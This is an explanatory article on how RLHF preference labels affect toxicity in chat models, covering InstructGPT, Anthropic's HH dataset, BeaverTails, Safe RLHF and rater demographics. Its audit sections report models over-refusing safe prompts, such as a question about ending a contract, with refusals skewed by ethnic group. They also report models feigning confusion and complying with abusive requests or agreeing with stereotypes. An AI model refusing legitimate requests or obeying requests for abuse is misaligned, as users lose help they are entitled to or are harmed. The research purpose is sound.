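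But the rule applied to all the training data, including the example answers used for SFT, and SFT produced no such rise, possibly because only 0.9 per cent of its prompts, a little over 100, involved sensitive content. For the reward model the share was 6.9 per cent, about 2,300 prompts. That still isn't many, given that "sensitive" included politics and sex as well as abuse. Labellers may seldom have had to choose between an abusive answer and a polite refusal.

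InstructGPT could have learned to write abuse on request even if labellers rarely preferred it. Thousands of rankings of summaries, stories and emails would have trained the reward model to give higher scores to answers that did what the prompt asked. The language model could then have generalised this to requests for insults. If so, telling labellers to put harmlessness first would have changed only a small share of the labels, and might not have changed the model's behaviour.

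The results for smaller models also suggest that general obedience matters. OpenAI trained three sizes of InstructGPT with the same reward model, and therefore the same labels. Told to be offensive, the smallest version scored 0.263, barely above the 0.250 of a GPT-3 model of the same size. The middle version scored 0.512, against 0.261 for its GPT-3 equivalent. The labels' effect therefore varied widely with the model trained on them. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, because the largest version scored lower than the middle one.

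When given no instruction, InstructGPT and GPT-3 had almost the same toxicity scores. RLHF may not have changed that behaviour, so the helpfulness rule isn't needed to explain the result. The rule would still have given labellers little reason to correct the behaviour, because OpenAI's instructions treated continuing text as a legitimate task, and the most faithful continuation of a nasty sentence is often nasty.

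A direct test would be to have labellers rank the same answers to the same prompts again, this time putting harmlessness first, and then train a second model on the new rankings. Ouyang and colleagues did not report such a test.

The closest comparison comes from Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained some models only on helpfulness labels and others on harmlessness labels as well. The helpfulness-only models were far easier to provoke into harmful answers. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, also describes the models trained on both kinds of label as significantly more harmless.

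Bai and colleagues trained some reward models only on helpfulness. These models did much worse than chance at predicting which of two answers labellers would consider less harmful, meaning they usually scored the more harmful answer higher. On hostile prompts, training a model to reward helpfulness had also trained it to reward harm, as the case against OpenAI's rule requires.

But besides changing a priority, Anthropic added about 44,000 comparisons from conversations in which labellers were trying to provoke the model. If OpenAI had reversed its rule without collecting more prompts of that kind, the effect might have been much smaller. Most likely, the helpfulness rule removed a possible check on abuse, while general training in obedience was the main cause of it.

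### Anthropic's decision to leave harm undefined

Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness labels in separate tasks. For helpfulness, labellers asked the model for assistance and chose the better of two answers at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to make the model misbehave and chose the *more* harmful answer. Anthropic told them to get the model to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" but let them decide what that meant.

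Bai and colleagues say they wanted to test training methods, not to define "helpful" and "harmless". They also thought human feedback was most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to write as rules. They hoped varied judgements from many people would be worth as much as a smaller set of labels with stricter checks.

In practice, Anthropic gave its regular labellers a good deal of guidance. One message suggested tricking the model into continuing a list of swear words or giving tips on robbing a bank. It also suggested treating factual errors on vital matters as harmful, at least when the model stated them confidently. An answer labelled "more harmful" could therefore contain bad language, help with a crime or a dangerous mistake. A reward model trained on these labels learns a mixture of all three, and a single label doesn't show which one the labeller had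 in mind.

The helpfulness task also involved some harm judgements. Its longer instructions required the model to be polite and friendly at all times and to refuse highly inappropriate requests. Even so, the models trained only on helpfulness were easy to provoke into toxic output. A general request for politeness apparently has little effect if the training conversations seldom test it.

Anthropic chose its labellers mainly for the quality of their writing and did not filter them for agreement with its researchers. Bai and colleagues later found that the two groups agreed about 63 per cent of the time, which they call poor. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Even so, the models trained on these labels became much less harmful. Labels can be right on average even when individual ones are unreliable.

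### Fourteen kinds of harm

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Peking University, describes a dataset of more than 330,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs. The questions came mostly from Anthropic's attempts to provoke its models, and the answers from a small open model called Alpaca-7B. Labellers checked each pair against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, discrimination, violence, privacy violations, self-harm and animal abuse. An answer counted as "safe" only if it posed no risk in any category. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's public dataset, also highlights this rule.

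Several of these categories cover toxicity in the sense of rudeness. Foul language and strong negative emotion come under hate speech and offensive language. Bullying, harassment and teaching people to swear come under "non-violent unethical behavior".

Labellers had to judge the question and answer together. If a user makes a prejudiced remark and the model replies "I agree!", the instructions class the exchange as unsafe because the model hasn't challenged the prejudice, even though the reply contains no rude word. This is an advantage over scorers that react to vocabulary. When Ji and colleagues tried Perspective on their test set, it gave low scores to answers about terrorism and animal abuse that people had judged harmful. It also flagged harmless replies to sexually explicit questions.

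At first, labellers gave one overall judgement of safety and ranked the answers in the same step. The researchers and labellers disagreed so much about what counted as harmless that the researchers rejected every batch they inspected in the first two weeks. Splitting the judgement into 14 separate questions raised agreement by about 15 per cent. Over two months, labellers' agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70 per cent to around 90 per cent.

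Some of that rise must come from labellers learning what the researchers wanted. Candidates had to match the researchers' answers on 90 per cent of an entry test, and about 70 of roughly 200 people passed. As with OpenAI's screening, high agreement shows that labellers applied the definition consistently, but not whether the definition was good. Under these instructions, a strong political opinion can count as unsafe, though many people would not consider it harmful.

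The gain in consistency was also limited. In the full dataset, labellers agreed 82 per cent of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 61 per cent of the time on which of two answers was less harmful. The second figure is no better than the 63 per cent at Anthropic, although the two measure different things. Detailed categories seem to help labellers judge whether an answer is safe, but they help less when both answers are unsafe and a labeller has to say which is worse. Reward models learn from that kind of ranking.

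BeaverTails also handles the conflict between helpfulness and harm better than InstructGPT. Its labellers ranked every set of answers twice. In the harmlessness ranking, safe answers always came above unsafe ones. In the helpfulness ranking, labellers had to ignore law and morality, so a detailed answer to a request for racist speech could come first. The developer then decides how much weight to give each ranking, and could use the same answers to train one model that puts helpfulness first and another that puts harmlessness first. InstructGPT's labellers made that trade-off themselves within a single ranking, so nobody can separate the two judgements afterwards.

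### Kenyan workers and OpenAI's filter

The most widely reported labelling work behind ChatGPT served a different purpose. OpenAI hired Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Kenya, to label toxic text. TIME published Perrigo's investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, in January 2023. OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages in November 2021, according to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content* (2023). Quartz reports pay of between $1.32 and $2 an hour for work done between November 2021 and February 2022.

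The workers read examples of hate speech, violence and sexual abuse and sorted them by type. OpenAI used their labels to build a detector similar to those social media companies use to find and remove abusive posts. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023) reports that OpenAI confirmed the Kenyan workers had helped develop a tool that tags problematic content.

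A detector of this kind is a filter. It learns from labels on single passages, such as "this is hate speech", and estimates whether new text belongs to the same category. It can block an abusive answer before the user sees it, but it doesn't change the model that wrote the answer. A reward model differs in that it learns from comparisons, and its scores change how the language model writes.

Press coverage has sometimes blurred this distinction. A later TIME profile of Richard Mathenge, one of the Kenyan workers, describes the work as training ChatGPT not to parrot toxic material. That is a fair summary of the aim, but readers could take it to mean that he and his colleagues ranked ChatGPT's answers. InstructGPT's rankings came from contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI. None of the 19 who answered OpenAI's survey was Kenyan, but the survey was voluntary, so some of the others may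 have been.

The two kinds of label also fail in different ways. If the Kenyan workers overlooked a type of insult, the filter would probably let it through. If InstructGPT's labellers ranked an insulting answer first because the user had asked for it, training would make the model more likely to give similar answers, which a filter might then have to catch.

### What companies disclose now

Outsiders still know very little about the people who label answers for current chat models. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that users cannot find out who a model's labellers are or what biases they bring. Even their own statement that half of OpenAI's labellers are Filipino or Bangladeshi closely resembles the InstructGPT survey from three years earlier, where the figure was 44 per cent of only 19 respondents.

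OpenAI publishes a good deal in its Model Spec and system cards about how its finished models should behave and how often they fall short. These documents are useful for choosing a model, but a rule for the model is different from an instruction to a labeller. They don't show how labellers treated an answer that obeyed the user but insulted someone else, or how many training prompts raised that conflict. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported the rule for such conflicts and at least the share of prompts with sensitive content.

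Some labels now come from people who receive no labelling instructions. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and Lodoen and Orchard presume that OpenAI uses these choices to train future reward models. If so, a user who asks for an insult and picks the crueller of two versions is acting as a labeller without having been given a definition of harm.

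## How comparisons between bad answers become a reward

A preference pair records only that a labeller found one answer less harmful than another, so both answers may be harmful. If both of a model's answers to a provocation are insults, the labeller still has to choose one, and the milder insult goes into the training data as the preferred answer.

### Two insults and a gap of 1.39

Suppose 100 labellers see the same two insulting answers and 80 prefer the milder one. The reward model predicts a choice by applying the logistic function σ to the gap between two scores, so it fits these labels best when

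σ(gap) = 0.8, which gives gap = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The average loss at that gap is about 0.50. The loss depends only on the gap, so scores of 101.39 and 100 fit as well as 1.39 and 0, and the scores don't show that either insult is unacceptable. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, warns against treating a raw reward score as an absolute measure.

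The added constant can differ between prompts, because labellers only compare answers to the same prompt. A mild insult in reply to one question can therefore score higher than a courteous reply to another.

The lack of a zero point matters little, because RLHF only has to favour the better answers to a given prompt, and adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change their order. Suppose labellers also compare the milder insult with a polite reply, and 95 per cent prefer the polite reply. It will then score ln 19, or about 2.94, above the milder insult, so training will favour politeness.

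If labellers never see a polite reply to that prompt, its score depends on what the reward model learned from other prompts. The model may have learned to give polite answers high scores, or to reward some other feature that preferred answers tend to share, such as being short or vague. This kind of extrapolation can be useful, according to the textbook, but the data don't determine how the model will score a polite reply.

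### What labellers preferred in the HH dataset

Anthropic's HH dataset contains many pairs in which both answers are bad. In the harmlessness part, labellers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful of two answers. The dataset treats the other answer as preferred, even if it is also harmful.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues checked these answers for their audit, *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They read a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 harmlessness conversations themselves.

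| Verdict on the preferred answer | What the model did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Declined for safety reasons, or explained why the request was harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Misunderstood, repeated the request, asked for more information or wrote nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Went along with the request, or expressed harmful opinions about a minority | 43.7% |

In one conversation, a user posing as a detective wants to frame somebody for a murder and is considering a homeless man. The rejected answer suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. The preferred answer asks whether the user has any homeless friends to frame instead. The labeller's choice is reasonable, but the preferred answer is still harmful.

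"Harmful" here covers much more than toxic text, so the 43.7 per cent is not a rate of abusive language. The provocations included racist and offensive language, but also theft, drugs and requests for people's home addresses. Some were barely provocative, such as a question about whether time only flows forward.

Only one person read each conversation. When Chehbouni and colleagues had 400 conversations read twice, the totals were similar, at 162 and 170 harmful answers. Agreement on individual answers was only moderate, at 0.50 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), so the overall split is more reliable than the judgment on any single answer.

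A separate review, described in *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), supports the human audit. GPT-4 Turbo checked 2,000 random items from the HH dataset and flagged 9.7 per cent for harm. The human audit's figure was 43.7 per cent, but about 73 per cent of the dataset is about helpfulness. If that part contained no harmful preferred answers, the audit would imply a rate of about 12 per cent overall. GPT-4 Turbo also found that the labellers had ranked the answers wrongly in only 0.9 per cent of cases. So labellers can nearly always be right about which answer is better and still leave many harmful answers marked as preferred.

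### Learning to refuse, or to sound confused

To see what models learn from these pairs, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They chose older models without extensive safety training. They trained one version of each model on only the helpfulness pairs and another on the full dataset. For a third version, they removed every prompt containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers and then trained it with DPO.

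The researchers tested the models on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. One of the safe prompts is a question about how to terminate a contract.

| Model | Training pairs | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 | Full dataset | 34% | 61% |
| GPT-2 | Identity terms removed | 23% | 49% |
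| Pythia | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1% |
| Pythia | Full dataset | 16% | 44% |
| Pythia | Identity terms removed | 17% | 39% |
| OPT | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1% |
| OPT | Full dataset | 26% | 63% |
| OPT | Identity terms removed | 21% | 59% |

The harmlessness pairs clearly taught the models to refuse, but GPT-2 also refused a third of the safe prompts. Many of these were confused answers that the researchers counted as refusals because they contained phrases such as "I'm sorry". After training on the full dataset, Pythia replied that it didn't understand the question about contracts, whereas the version trained only on helpfulness answered it.

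The models most likely learned to sound confused whenever a prompt looked sensitive from the 44.5 per cent of preferred answers that were merely unhelpful. Labellers sensibly preferred a useless answer to an abusive one, but over thousands of pairs their choices rewarded this confusion. The word "sorry" appeared in 20 per cent of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full dataset and in 0.1 per cent after training on helpfulness alone.

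Refusal rates also differed between groups. Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each of the 50 identity terms into XSTest's prompts about discrimination, keeping the questions otherwise identical. GPT-2 refused 92 per cent of the safe versions that mentioned African Americans and 88 per cent of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30 per cent for "young" and 20 per cent for "older".

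Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the dataset's provocations than in its requests for help, while "old" and "young" show the opposite pattern. A model trained on it can easily learn to treat a group's name as a sign that a prompt is harmful. Removing identity terms took out only about 4 per cent of the training pairs, yet GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts fell from 34 to 23 per cent, with declines for nearly every group. This result supports the explanation, but the explanation is incomplete because Pythia's refusals of safe prompts rose slightly and all three models refused fewer unsafe prompts.

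An appendix to the audit reports a test on RealToxicityPrompts that used an open-source classifier instead of Perspective. Given a toxic opening and 25 tries at continuing it, GPT-2 had a 54 per cent chance of producing at least one toxic continuation after helpfulness training alone, and a 16 per cent chance after training on the full dataset. For the other two models, the chances were 65 and 60 per cent after helpfulness training alone, and 44 and 49 per cent after training on the full dataset. Adding the flawed harm labels therefore made the models less toxic than helpfulness labels alone did. Some of GPT-2's large improvement may come from apologetic non-answers, which are rarely toxic.

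### Why toxicity barely changed in another study

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) used the same dataset in *More RLHF, More Trust?* but asked whether the full training process made a model less toxic than before. They trained Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on about 100,000 pairs. They first applied SFT to each model using the preferred answers, then used either DPO or reinforcement learning with a reward model.

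For the toxicity test, the models continued about 1,200 RealToxicityPrompts openings known to provoke toxic text and another 1,200 non-toxic ones. A system message told them either to follow human morals or to use toxic and disrespectful language. Each opening's score was the highest Perspective score among its five continuations.

Toxicity rose slightly after SFT and then fell slightly, leaving a negligible net change in all four combinations of opening and system message. The training was strong enough to change other behavior, since the models' rate of agreement with stereotypes about groups of people rose from less than 0.4 to more than 0.8. Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness pairs had taught the models to agree with the user.

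To explain the toxicity result, the researchers scored the training answers themselves:

| Answers in the training data | Average toxicity | Share scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.13 | 5.7% |
| Rejected | 0.18 | 8.6% |

SFT trains the model to imitate only the preferred answers, including the toxic ones. The comparison step then trains the model away from toxicity, because the rejected answer is usually the more toxic of the two. According to Li and colleagues, this may not be enough to undo the damage from SFT.

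On this account, the damage comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) treating a "preferred" answer as a good example, when the label only means that it was better than the alternative. InstructGPT's SFT stage used answers that labellers had written as good examples, and toxicity fell at that stage. However, the two projects differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison.

The explanation is only partly convincing. At most 14.3 per cent of the pairs can contain a highly toxic answer, so the large majority can teach a model little about producing or avoiding severe toxicity. Imitating answers that are toxic 5.7 per cent of the time should also make a model worse only if it would otherwise be toxic less often. An untrained model is probably toxic more often than that when given openings chosen to provoke toxic text. The small rise after SFT may be noise, since the changes probably fall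 within the margin of error.

Li and colleagues estimated mathematically how much each training example contributed to the changes, and the estimates broadly fit their account. A more direct test would be to remove the toxic preferred answers, repeat SFT and see whether the rise disappears.

Different baselines may explain why Li and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the large drops in the audit. They compared trained models with untrained ones, while the audit compared models trained on all the labels with models trained only on helpfulness. If helpfulness training makes a model more toxic, harmlessness labels could cancel that increase and leave the model about as toxic as it was before training. This is plausible because Bai and colleagues found that models trained only on helpfulness were easy to provoke. But the audit and Li and colleagues' study also used different scorers and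 sampled the models differently, so the baselines may not be the whole explanation.

### One score for many faults

A single reward score also doesn't show why labellers preferred an answer. Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's car. One answer politely explains how, and the other refuses and calls the user a worthless thief. Most labellers asked about harm would rightly choose the rude refusal. Training on that pair rewards everything that distinguishes the refusal, including the insult. The reward model needs other pairs, such as a rude refusal and a polite one, to learn that labellers wanted the refusal and merely tolerated the rudeness.

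The HH dataset doesn't label the type or severity of harm. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that a prompt about the words somebody might spell in alphabet soup carries the same weight as one about a violent crime. They argue that privacy, social bias and help with crime are different problems that need different remedies.

When a single score combines helpfulness and harm, helpfulness can offset harm. If a reward model in effect adds 2 points for a complete answer and subtracts 1.5 for an insult, a complete but insulting answer scores 0.5 and a polite refusal scores 0, so RLHF favours the insulting answer. A larger penalty would reverse this ranking, but a sufficiently helpful answer could still outweigh it.

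Pairs labelled for different reasons can also contradict each other. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) gives an example from the HH dataset in which a user asks for a US senator's home address. The preferred answer cheerfully offers to help, and the rejected one politely declines. A model trained on that pair learns to comply with a kind of request that other pairs in the dataset teach it to refuse.

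Researchers often describe the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness as unavoidable. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 papers citing Anthropic's work and found that half mentioned the conflict, usually as a necessary consequence of safety rather than a result of poor data or crude objectives. Sometimes the conflict is real, as when a user wants instructions for a murder. But a model that refuses a harmless question because it names an ethnic group fails at both goals.

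### Scoring help and harm separately

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train two models in place of one. A reward model learns from rankings of helpfulness, and a "cost model" learns from rankings of harm. Labellers also mark each answer as safe or unsafe, whatever the other answer in the pair is like. The cost model uses both kinds of label, and a higher cost c means more harm:

loss = −log σ( c(worse) − c(milder) ) − log σ( s(worse) × c(worse) ) − log σ( s(milder) × c(milder) )

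Here s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual comparison. The other two fix a zero point by pushing the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe answers below it.

In the earlier example, labellers would mark both insults as unsafe. If the cost model gives the harsher one 2.39 and the milder one 1, the last two terms add up to 0.40. Lowering both costs by 4 would leave the comparison unchanged but raise their sum to 4.84, so the cost model can no longer make both insults look acceptable by shifting the scale.

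The language model then learns to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost, which measures harm, at or below zero. A multiplier sets how heavily cost counts. It rises while the answers are too harmful and falls once they are within the limit, so the weight given to harm relative to helpfulness isn't fixed.

Dai and colleagues would have preferred to limit the cost of every answer, but found that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average. This allows individual answers to exceed the limit. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which is within the limit. The developer can add a safety margin, but a model could still occasionally produce severe abuse if its other answers were safe enough.

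The researchers ran three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, and human evaluators found the result both more helpful and less harmful. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, compared the approach with ordinary RLHF on three Alpaca models. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model won against its own starting version:

| Model | Harmlessness, one overall preference | Harmlessness, separate labels | Helpfulness, one overall preference | Helpfulness, separate labels |
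|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 86.1% | 86.5% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Alpaca 2 | 88.6% | 94.0% | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| Alpaca 3 | 86.8% | 92.5% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

All three models did better on both harmlessness and helpfulness with separate labels, although Alpaca 1 gained only 0.4 percentage points in harmlessness. This counts against the idea that making a model safer must make it less useful. However, the training method also changed, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement. A win rate is also a relative measure and doesn't show how many of the winning answers were still harmful.

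A single cost score still combines insults, burglary tips and privacy violations. But it handles the rude refusal better than an ordinary reward model does if labellers count the insult as unsafe by itself. They would then label both answers about the car unsafe, and neither would get a cost below zero.

### Judging each answer by itself

Another remedy is to let labellers reject both answers. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) treat rejection as a third choice with a score fixed at zero. Suppose 24 per cent of labellers choose the milder insult, 6 per cent choose the harsher one and 70 per cent reject both. The milder insult then scores ln(0.24 / 0.70), or −1.07, and the harsher one −2.46. The gap is still 1.39, but both scores are now below zero, which marks both answers as unacceptable.

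Rho and Lee developed their method for systems that generate several answers and show the user the one with the highest reward. An ordinary reward model will pick the least bad answer even if all of them are poor. In their tests, these failures more than doubled as the number of answers rose from 1 to 32. A system that could stop when no answer was good enough reduced the failures by 70 per cent. They ran these tests on the sentiment of film reviews, so the benefit for abusive text is unproven.

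HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset, already let labellers say that neither answer was valid. HelpSteer2-Preference removed those examples before training, so the reward model never learned from the rejections.

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, give each answer a verdict before comparing any answers. The verdicts run from helpful compliance at the top to harmful compliance at the bottom. Two answers with the same verdict don't form a pair, so when both go along with an abusive request, normally neither would become the preferred answer.

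Lyu and Rahmani trained a model on 465 such pairs, but this didn't cure over-refusal. The model's refusals of safe but suspicious-looking prompts fell only from 45.2 to 40.8 per cent. Its refusals of toxic prompts also fell slightly, from 86.1 to 85.0 per cent. The small number of training pairs may have limited the change.

The absolute quality of the answers matters even when a developer uses comparisons. *AIR* (2025), a study of preference data, found that pairs rated 9 and 7 train better models than pairs rated 3 and 1, although the gap is the same. The tests measured general ability, not toxicity. Some researchers skip comparisons and train directly on ratings of single answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), for example, uses PKU-SafeRLHF's severity ratings from 0 to 3.

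Relative labels are still in use, however. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reprints a prompt that instructs an AI judge to choose the "more harmless" of two answers, even if both are harmful. If they are equally harmless, the judge must choose the more helpful one. Given two equally vicious insults, this rule would favour the one that better satisfied the user.

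Absolute labels also depend on how harm is defined. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on a safety checker, applied stricter rules to the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, and some labels changed. Most of these were on borderline answers that stated facts neutrally but could still have helped someone do harm.

### Newer data and larger models

Newer datasets don't necessarily contain better preferred answers. In BeaverTails, 45 per cent of the preferred answers are harmful by the dataset's own labels, similar to the share in the audit of the HH dataset. In the even newer PKU-SafeRLHF, Kumar and colleagues found that 82.2 per cent of the preferred answers were unsafe.

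They reached that figure by having GPT-4o-mini classify both answers in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from the HH dataset. Their published totals imply the following breakdown:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 82% | 5% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 16% | 8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 2% |
| Safe | Safe | 2% | 85% |

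The labels in PKU-SafeRLHF favoured an unsafe answer over a safe one in only about 0.3 per cent of pairs, so Kumar and colleagues' own figures don't support their description of the labels as effectively inverted. The ranking was usually sound, but most pairs had no safe answer to choose. PKU-SafeRLHF also labels each answer as safe or unsafe, so a developer who wants safe examples can select them without relying on the ranking.

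The results in the HH column look far better than those of the human audit, partly because the two cover different material. The sample for GPT-4o-mini apparently included helpfulness pairs and left out longer conversations. The judge also tends to miss harm. When checked against human verdicts on 200 model answers, it made 14 errors, 13 of which were harmful answers it marked as safe.

Kumar and colleagues kept only the 10,931 pairs, out of 92,840, in which the preferred answer was safe and the rejected one unsafe. They used these to train three chat models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, whose safety training other developers had removed. After ordinary DPO, the models refused between 0 and 1.6 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 34 per cent for GPT-2 in the audit. When prompts involved hate, harassment or violence, 7.1 per cent of the models' answers were harmful.

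These results suggest that training on harm labels doesn't inevitably cause severe over-refusal. They can't show how much of the improvement came from cleaner pairs, because the models were also newer, larger and already trained to chat. GPT-2 may have refused so many safe prompts partly because it couldn't distinguish a question about ending a contract from one about ending a life.

Li and colleagues tested models only up to 7 billion parameters, but they expect similar toxicity trends in larger ones, because earlier research found that larger models are not inherently more trustworthy. The models behind ChatGPT and its competitors are probably far larger. They also usually produce at least one polite answer for labellers to choose, which should make pairs of insulting answers rarer. Outsiders can't check this, because the companies don't publish their preference pairs.

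## Whose sense of toxicity the labels carry

People disagree about what counts as rude. InstructGPT's labellers seem to have been mostly young graduates, and another team might have ranked some answers differently. The finished model might still have behaved the same way, because small differences between labellers can disappear during training.

Most studies of this problem examine only the labels. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, also trained models on the ratings of different groups and measured the models' output.

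### Men's and women's ratings

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, helpfulness, emotional awareness, sensitivity and stereotypical bias, for a total of 27,375 ratings, 5,475 of them for toxicity. The instructions defined toxicity as language that is rude, disrespectful or threatening, or that attacks cultural, racial or gender groups.

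Every prompt related to gender. A small model without safety filtering generated the answers, and the researchers sometimes told it to reply as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. Participants therefore saw answers ranging from violent abuse to warm praise of women.

According to the paper, men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. That figure is a difference in odds, based on an odds ratio of 0.821, rather than a difference in the ratings themselves. The gap is modest: if half of the women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45 per cent of otherwise similar men would agree.

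Ali and colleagues found no significant difference in toxicity ratings between Black and white participants, conservatives and liberals, Germans and Americans, or older and younger people. But Black and conservative participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness. The sample had only 138 Black participants and 208 conservatives, so it could have missed small differences in their toxicity ratings.

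People of the same gender also disagreed with one another. Agreement on toxicity ratings was 0.38 among both women and men, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Participants gave differing ratings to about 85 per cent of the answers, but this counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different. Three people choosing at random on a five-point scale would give differing ratings 96 per cent of the time.

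### What the models learned from each group

The researchers used DPO to train seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All seven were "uncensored" versions, meant to answer requests that an ordinary chat model refuses. For the gender comparison, they trained one version of each model on women's toxicity ratings and another on the same number of men's ratings. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1.

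The models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity on average than those trained on men's, a statistically significant difference. Training on everybody's toxicity ratings lowered the score by 0.242 compared with the original models, about seven times as much. Training only on ratings of emotional awareness lowered it by roughly 0.15. For these models, training on human ratings of this kind reduced toxicity far more than choosing women's ratings over men's.

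It isn't clear why the labellers' gender made a difference. DPO trains a model on which of two answers people rated better. If men had rated every answer slightly less toxic than women did, the order of the answers would have been the same, and so would what the models learned. Men and women may have ordered some answers differently, or men's more lenient ratings may have been bunched together, leaving fewer clear differences to learn from. Ali and colleagues didn't distinguish between these possibilities.

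Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge is another weak point. Two human experts checked it on 50 answers and agreed with it 85 per cent of the time, which is a small test for a difference of 0.035. When Kumar and colleagues checked the same model against human verdicts, it mostly erred by missing harm. That needn't distort a comparison if it misses harm equally often in both sets of answers. But if GPT-4o-mini's standard of toxicity is closer to women's than to men's, the models trained on women's ratings would get better scores even if men saw no improvement. Asking men and women to rate the trained models' answers without knowing which model wrote them would settle this.

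The results also cover only prompts about gender, where a difference between men and women is most likely. Labellers' gender may not have the same effect on other insults, such as those about somebody's intelligence. Commercial chat models have usually had some safety training, so they have less toxicity left to remove than these seven models did.

### Majority vote and its alternatives

When several people label the same answer and disagree, a developer has to decide what to do with their labels. Taking the majority view is common. Ali and colleagues compared it with other methods, and also tried merging the five points of their scale into three or two. The table shows how far each version lowered toxicity:

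| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| All ratings, two-point scale | −0.198 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One labeller's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than taking the majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters is useful information, and that majority vote weakens training by suppressing minority views.

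Another possible reason is that the methods left different amounts of data. Each answer had 3.1 ratings on average, and majority vote combines these into one. Requiring unanimity would leave only about 15 per cent of the 1,761 answers, or roughly 260, at the rate of disagreement the researchers report. They acknowledge that this method leaves fewer examples but don't give the number for each condition. Unanimous ratings may have done poorly only because 260 answers are too few.

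Averaging makes a fairer comparison with majority vote, because both leave one label per answer. It did nearly as well as keeping all the ratings, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But averaging hides who dissented, so its result counts somewhat against the idea that minority views made the difference.

A simpler explanation is that majority vote works badly with three people and five options. Suppose three labellers rate an answer 2, 3 and 5. No rating has a majority, so the method picks one at random and might choose 5. The average is 3.3, which rounds to 3 and better reflects their views. Majority vote did barely better than using one labeller's rating, which is to be expected if random tie-breaks decided many of the labels. InstructGPT's training data probably contained the same kind of noise, since most comparisons had only one labeller.

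The advantage of the five-point scale has a similar explanation. On a two-point scale, a mildly rude answer and a vicious one can both count as "toxic", so the label doesn't show which is worse. The researchers also dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version, which left it with less data. They made the shorter scales by merging ratings given on the longer one, and people offered only two options might have answered differently.

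The method of combining ratings and the training method both changed toxicity more than the labellers' gender did. Using all the ratings instead of a majority vote made a difference of 0.084, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. The training method had a larger effect. When the researchers trained models for both low toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, lowered it by only 0.020.

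### Members of a group and outsiders

Men's and women's ratings may differ because many insults in a set of prompts about gender target women. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) examined this kind of difference directly in *ModelCitizens*, a dataset of 6,822 social media posts about eight groups. The posts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities. For about two-thirds of them, GPT-4o added a comment before and after the post to imitate an online discussion.

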